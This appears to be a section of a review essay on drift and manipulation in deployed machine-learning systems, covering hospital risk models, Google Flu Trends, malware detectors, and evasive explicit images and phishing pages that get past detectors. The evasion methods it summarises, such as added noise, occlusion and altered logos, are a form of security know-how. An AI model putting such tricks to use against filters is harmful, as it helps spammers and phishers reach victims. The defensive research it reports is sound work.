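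Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covers first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Before the test, each health system had retrained the new model on its own past data, but Epic had also switched to a different type of model, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from local retraining.

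The new version still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, and another needed 37. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The results exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable at that stage. The tests began as soon as each site had installed the model, so they measure how well it transferred to that site but give almost no evidence of how its performance will change over time.

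### Deterioration alerts and mortality

A model with an AUROC of 0.79 may still help, although it gives a random patient who deteriorates a lower risk score than a random patient who doesn't about a fifth of the time. In July 2026, NEJM AI published a study of Epic's deterioration model at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when the score reaches the highest-risk level. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the study covered 23,132 patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower.

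*RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that response teams were called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Without the adjustment, the odds of death fell by 24%, so part of the improvement came from differences between the patients before and after the change. Other improvements in care over the same period could explain more of the fall. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and response teams. The study is therefore evidence for the whole programme, and a hospital that installed only the model should not expect the same result.

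This kind of success also makes monitoring harder, because a flagged patient whom the team saves looks like a false alarm in the records, as does a pupil who graduates after a dropout warning.

### Detecting drift without labels

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference sample and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. Many detectors use only the model's inputs or outputs, because both are available immediately.

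A simple input test compares the share of patients over 65 in two months. Suppose that share rises from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 patients a month, chance could easily explain the difference. With 100,000 a month, the difference is more than four standard errors and sets off an alarm. The change is equally harmless in both cases, so the alarm depends as much on the size of the hospital as on the danger. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* confirms that detection depends heavily on sample size. The paper, whose experiments include the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, also found that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to notice changes in its inputs.

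Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested three kinds of monitoring on two commercial programs that read chest X-rays, using past scans from two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. To monitor the inputs, a separate neural network turned each scan into a list of numbers, and the system flagged scans whose numbers were far from the average. It flagged only a few, mostly because of poor image quality.

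The output test keeps a running total of evidence that a program has begun to report a finding too often. Suppose it normally reports fluid on the lungs in 20% of scans, and the hospital wants to know if the odds have doubled, which would raise the rate to 33%. Each positive report adds log(0.333/0.2) = 0.51, and each negative one subtracts 0.18. In the usual version, the total can't fall below zero. At the normal rate the total tends to fall back towards zero, but at the higher rate it gains about 0.05 per scan, so it would take roughly 100 scans to reach an alarm limit of 5. Luis and colleagues adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, and set the limits so that false alarms would occur about 5% of the time. Most findings stayed stable.

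Neither kind of test can detect concept drift that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged, as when a new treatment halves the risk of death for patients with the same test results as before. Detecting this drift requires data on outcomes.

In Kopanitsa's study, outcome labels were delayed by one to three days for transfers to intensive care, three days to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. If a fault affects outpatient diagnoses from 1 January and the hospital evaluates each month's predictions once all their labels are in, it may not detect the fault until the end of March. A small hospital may then need several more months to tell a real decline from chance.

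In their third kind of monitoring, Luis and colleagues tracked the people using the programs. At ten points over three months, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the programs' reports. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suggest that readers at the second trust were starting to rely on the programs too much, but those readers may instead have learned when the programs were right. The data can't show which happened because they don't include the correct diagnoses.

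The trial's input and output results come from one of the two trusts, because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the researchers collected the other trust's data too late. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the platform.

### Retraining in hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used drift detection to decide when to retrain a neural network that predicted death within two weeks. Their data covered 143,049 general medical patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020, and they trained the network on the records up to 2018. To detect shifts, they compared the network's outputs on recent patients with its outputs on the original ones.

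The alarms did not always match what a doctor might expect. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage without causing a detectable shift. At another, a change in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused a shift, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. COVID-19 produced no overall shift, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work as well at academic ones.

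Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The model performed best when it was updated every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. Longer training on the new data made the model forget what it had learned before. As in the theory of slow drift, the best window depends on how fast the data change. Subasri and colleagues say other hospitals would have to tune these settings themselves.

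It is hard to say how much retraining helped. The paper reports that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the same paper gives the original model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 across several groups of diseases, so the 0.44 figure is probably a mistake. The study was also a replay of old records, and the researchers apparently chose the settings that performed best over the same 18 months for which they reported the gain.

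Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021, without retraining. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, even during the pandemic, but calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one.

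Alerts also became more frequent at the first hospital, where the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Staff would have received 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients for the same number of cases. The increase began before the pandemic and probably came from longer patient records, which gave the model more data. At the second hospital, the alert rate stayed at about 13%. The models remained as useful as before by a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms, but busy staff may disagree. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite another hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic.

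These results somewhat overstate how well the models would work in practice, because the researchers tested the models at the end of each stay, when the record was complete. A warning is useful only earlier, when much less is known. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models.

### Google Flu Trends

The most famous case of drift outside hospitals is Google Flu Trends. Starting in 2008, Google estimated flu activity from the number of searches for certain terms. The official US figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), give the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but take one to two weeks to appear. Google's estimates were available within about a day. Its engineers had chosen 45 terms out of 50 million because their popularity had matched the CDC figures in earlier years.

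In 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached about twice the CDC's figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

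Google's engineers blamed the high estimates on heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which led healthy people to search for information about flu. This is concept drift, since the same number of searches now corresponded to less illness. Lazer and colleagues objected that the estimates had already been too high the year before, and proposed two other causes. The first was a fault in the original model. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, many terms were bound to match the flu season for unrelated reasons, as searches for high school basketball did, so the model was partly detecting winter. The second was a pair of changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches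 without any increase in flu.

The evidence for the search engine's role is circumstantial, and outsiders couldn't test it properly because Google had not published the terms it used. The three explanations are also compatible, since changes in the news or in the software can easily disrupt a model that relies on accidental matches.

In this case, correct labels were available throughout, with only a short delay. Lazer and colleagues showed that a simple forecast from CDC figures a few weeks old had an average error about a third lower than Google's. Combining the two sources gave an error about half of Google's. Regular recalibration against the official figures would therefore have kept the search data useful.

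### What monitoring is tested and required

In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies tell hospitals to expect performance to decline and to re-evaluate their tools at least once a year. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews. These consistently recommended monitoring after deployment but contained little mature evidence from systems in routine care, and there was no standard for how much change should trigger action. El Arab and colleagues add that reviews often draw on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The Luis, Subasri and Cabanillas Silva studies described above all used past data, and none tested whether an alarm or an update improved a system that doctors were using at the time.

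The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made it easier to update AI software that it regulates as a medical device. A manufacturer can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new data, and explains how it will test them and what their risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

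The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime, and organisations that use them must monitor their operation and report risks to the provider. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against biased outputs feeding into later training. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the provider specified in advance don't require a new assessment. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

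## Records and surveys of manipulation in systems in use

Social networks and email providers never receive a list of the attacks they missed. They learn of some when investigators search old data with a better detector, analysts review doubtful cases, or people report what reached them. Each of these methods misses some attacks and is most likely to miss the most successful ones.

### Explicit images on social media

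Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied spammers who put coloured rectangles over explicit images. The researchers collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese sites, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. Both sites forbid explicit content, but advertisers post it to promote pornography, gambling and other illicit products.

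To find images that ordinary filters had missed, the team used the fact that an advertiser has to show contact details, such as a web address or a QR code, and enough of a body to attract customers. Its program kept pictures containing text or a code, located each person in them and checked that region separately for explicit content. It then ran four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counted an explicit image as evasive if at least one of them missed it.

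The program found 4,353 evasive images, or about one in 930. All the techniques in the table are visible to the viewer.

| Change to the picture | Share of evasive images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Altered colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined techniques, and 816 images used at least three. Each detector caught 28% to 40% of the images, and 36% got past all four. The sample includes only images that at least one detector had missed, so these rates do not measure how well the detectors handle explicit images in general.

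The team also searched the collection for laboratory-style adversarial examples, with changes almost too small to see, that got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their program could have caught such images, they made 200 with a strong gradient-based attack on Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and the program caught 196.

The study found no adversarial examples among the 4,353 images. If the images were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of evasive images were adversarial examples. But three campaigns produced 56% of the images, and the largest campaign made 1,238 of its 1,325 images from a single picture. The study therefore shows the habits of a small number of advertisers. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues is also meant to expose this kind of repetition, in which one picture has more than a thousand variants.

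The true number of evasive images was probably higher, because the program missed 15% of the evasive ones in a test on 500 labelled images. It also ignores any picture in which it finds no contact details. A smaller search on Twitter found six such images among 80,000, about a fourteenth of the Chinese rate. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

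### Phishing pages that got past a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or other data. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that compares each page with the genuine sites of well-known brands. The detector classifies a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a brand's site without being that site, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. It queues pages in between for human analysts. Companies tune such detectors to avoid false alarms, so many phishing pages get through.

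Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a security company whose detector had returned uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these pages differed from everything in the training data. The team closely examined a small subset of the rest and found simple visual tricks that attackers have used for decades. Most of the failures therefore came from changes that the developers could not have predicted, and the team found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

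The last finding is weaker than it seems because of how the team obtained these pages. If the detector sorted pages as Draganovic and colleagues describe, analysts saw only those with middling scores. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector would aim for a score low enough to pass as harmless, and analysts would not see a page that achieved it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

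In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common simple tricks are. They ran research detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, then reviewed 1,000 pages that each detector had missed. The table gives the results for four detectors that rely on logos.

| Detector | Visible change | Of which outdated logo | Logo looked genuine |
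|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 0.8% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 10.2% | 24.0% |

An outdated logo may not be a deliberate trick, since the attacker may only have copied an old page. Excluding outdated logos, the share of visible changes falls to between 34% and 66%. Drift also affects the detectors, since brands redesign their logos. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to Phishpedia's reference list, the detector caught 88% of the pages that imitated brands on the list, up from 74%. It caught 70% of the full collection, which included pages imitating brands not on the list.

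Many of the missed pages whose logos looked genuine had similarity scores just below the detector's threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may have adjusted these logos to stay below it. But the same pattern would appear without any adjustment, because a missed page must score below the threshold and a good imitation will usually score close to it.

A phishing page that the detector misses does harm only if it also deceives a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past the commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. A company with limited time should therefore start by fixing the detector errors that also fool people.

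Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had got through every layer of security at five companies and that employees reported over ten months. Most belonged to small campaigns, which give automated filters little data to learn from. Relying on employee reports finds attacks that an analyst's queue would miss, but only when a recipient becomes suspicious and reports the message.

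### Malware that changes over time

In malware detection, drift and manipulation are hard to separate. Cavallaro (2023), in *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, notes that attackers respond immediately to a new detection system, which shifts the data. Software also changes for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as when a new version of Android adds functions. Yet researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors.

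The F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so it is high only if both are high.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested whether malware detectors' good results came from how researchers had divided their data. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% malware, which is close to most estimates for Android as a whole. They tested two well-known detectors: DREBIN, a linear rule, and MaMaDroid, which combines many decision trees.

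| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The same years, with 90% malware in both sets | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the random split, the researchers divided the apps into ten parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family of 20 apps first appeared in 2015, a detector installed at the end of 2014 would have been trained on none of them. A random split would put about 18 of them in the training data each time, so the detector would easily recognise the other two.

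The last row shows a different error. The detectors are tested on the same later years as in the third row, but their scores look excellent because malware makes up 90% of the apps. A program that labeled every app malware would be useless, yet it would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 100% on this test, for an F1 score of 0.947. DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored about the same.

A third error is to collect harmless and malicious apps from different periods. A detector can then tell them apart by signs of their age, such as the Android functions they use. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a realistic test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must match its share among apps in use.

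Under these conditions, a neural network performed best of the three detectors, with an average F1 score of 0.64 over the two years, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. A buyer relying on the results in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, whose performance deteriorated most over time.

Even these lower scores may be too high. The team labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They treated an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and left out the apps in between. Malware that fooled every antivirus program therefore counts as harmless, and correctly flagging it counts as an error. In addition, malware authors in 2015 and 2016 were responding to the antivirus products of the time. Widespread use of DREBIN would have given them a reason to evade it too.

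The data cannot show how much of the decline was due to such responses. When a family of malware disappears, its developers may have rewritten it to avoid detection or moved on to something more profitable. The operator sees the same decline either way and usually retrains the detector. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, finds that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

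### What practitioners report

Surveys can cover systems whose data outsiders never see. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, of which 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The 28 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could lie between about 72% and 98%.

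Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they worried about. Organisations tended to have more defences if they had met threats or expected to become a target. Others saw no need, and some replied "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems. That reply became the title of the survey's first version in 2022. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) cite an earlier study, "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems", and find this attitude unsurprising because companies have little reason to pay for defences that researchers keep breaking.

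A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared the six most studied types of attack with how companies use machine learning. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers rarely have.

Several biases affect answers to such surveys. Practitioners can report only attacks they have noticed, and an organisation without the tools to protect its models probably also lacks the tools to notice an attack. Companies that know of an attack may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Both biases make attacks look rarer than they are. But people interested in security are more likely to answer a survey about it, which may make concern and defences look more common than they are.

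Companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Those that sell protection gain when attacks seem serious, while those that operate the systems gain when the systems seem safe. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" has co-authors from two security companies and from Meta, which owns Facebook. The security companies had no obvious reason to play down sophisticated attacks, which makes the phishing result more credible. But Meta benefits from a favourable account of Facebook's spam filter, another of the paper's case studies.

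### Do academic threat models match practice?

Most research on evasion assumes the attacker makes small changes to ordinary test inputs, often with full knowledge of the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how this research applied to real image systems or to other fields.

Critics of the standard threat model argue mainly that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and that defenders should prepare for the most likely attacks first. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied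 on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach, but researchers who count only queries would call it worse.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the filter by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered a reaction. Experiments on a single model omit these layers and delays. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning, and three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money.

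The critics' case is particularly strong for systems that detect network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients and usually cannot query the model. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews ignored how modern models keep changing, which can make an attack on an earlier version useless. Malware authors face a similar restriction. As Cavallaro explains, an altered program must still run, do its harm and look plausible, whereas an altered picture is always a valid picture.

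Defenders of the standard research reply that the lack of evidence is unsurprising, since a successful attack may look like an ordinary error. They also argue that attackers do not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. Spammers already do roughly this when they try variations until one gets through. Gradient attacks perform the same search with more guidance, so experiments with them still help to show where a system is weak.

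Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly. They altered the logos on pages of 110 brands, either visibly or with the small calculated changes common in research, and combined these pages with fake web addresses. The table shows the share of these pages that two detectors recognised as phishing.

| Logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 24% | 68% |
| Small calculated changes | 21% | 59% |
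| Visible changes | 19% | 53% |

The visible changes were easier to make and did more damage. This supports the critics, although attacks designed for each detector might have worked better.

The dispute involves two separate assumptions, and academic threat models seem to be wrong about both. They often assume that attackers know more than they do, as the survey of 271 practitioners found, but they also limit attackers to changes far smaller than those on the Chinese sites. Underestimating the size of the changes is the more dangerous error, because attackers can succeed with changes that the test never included, whereas overestimating their knowledge only makes the test harder to pass.

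Inspecting a random sample of the inputs that detectors confidently accept would help operators determine whether sophisticated attacks occur, but it would be expensive. If one accepted page in 10,000 were such an attack, analysts would have to examine about 30,000 pages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and they could still fail to recognise it.
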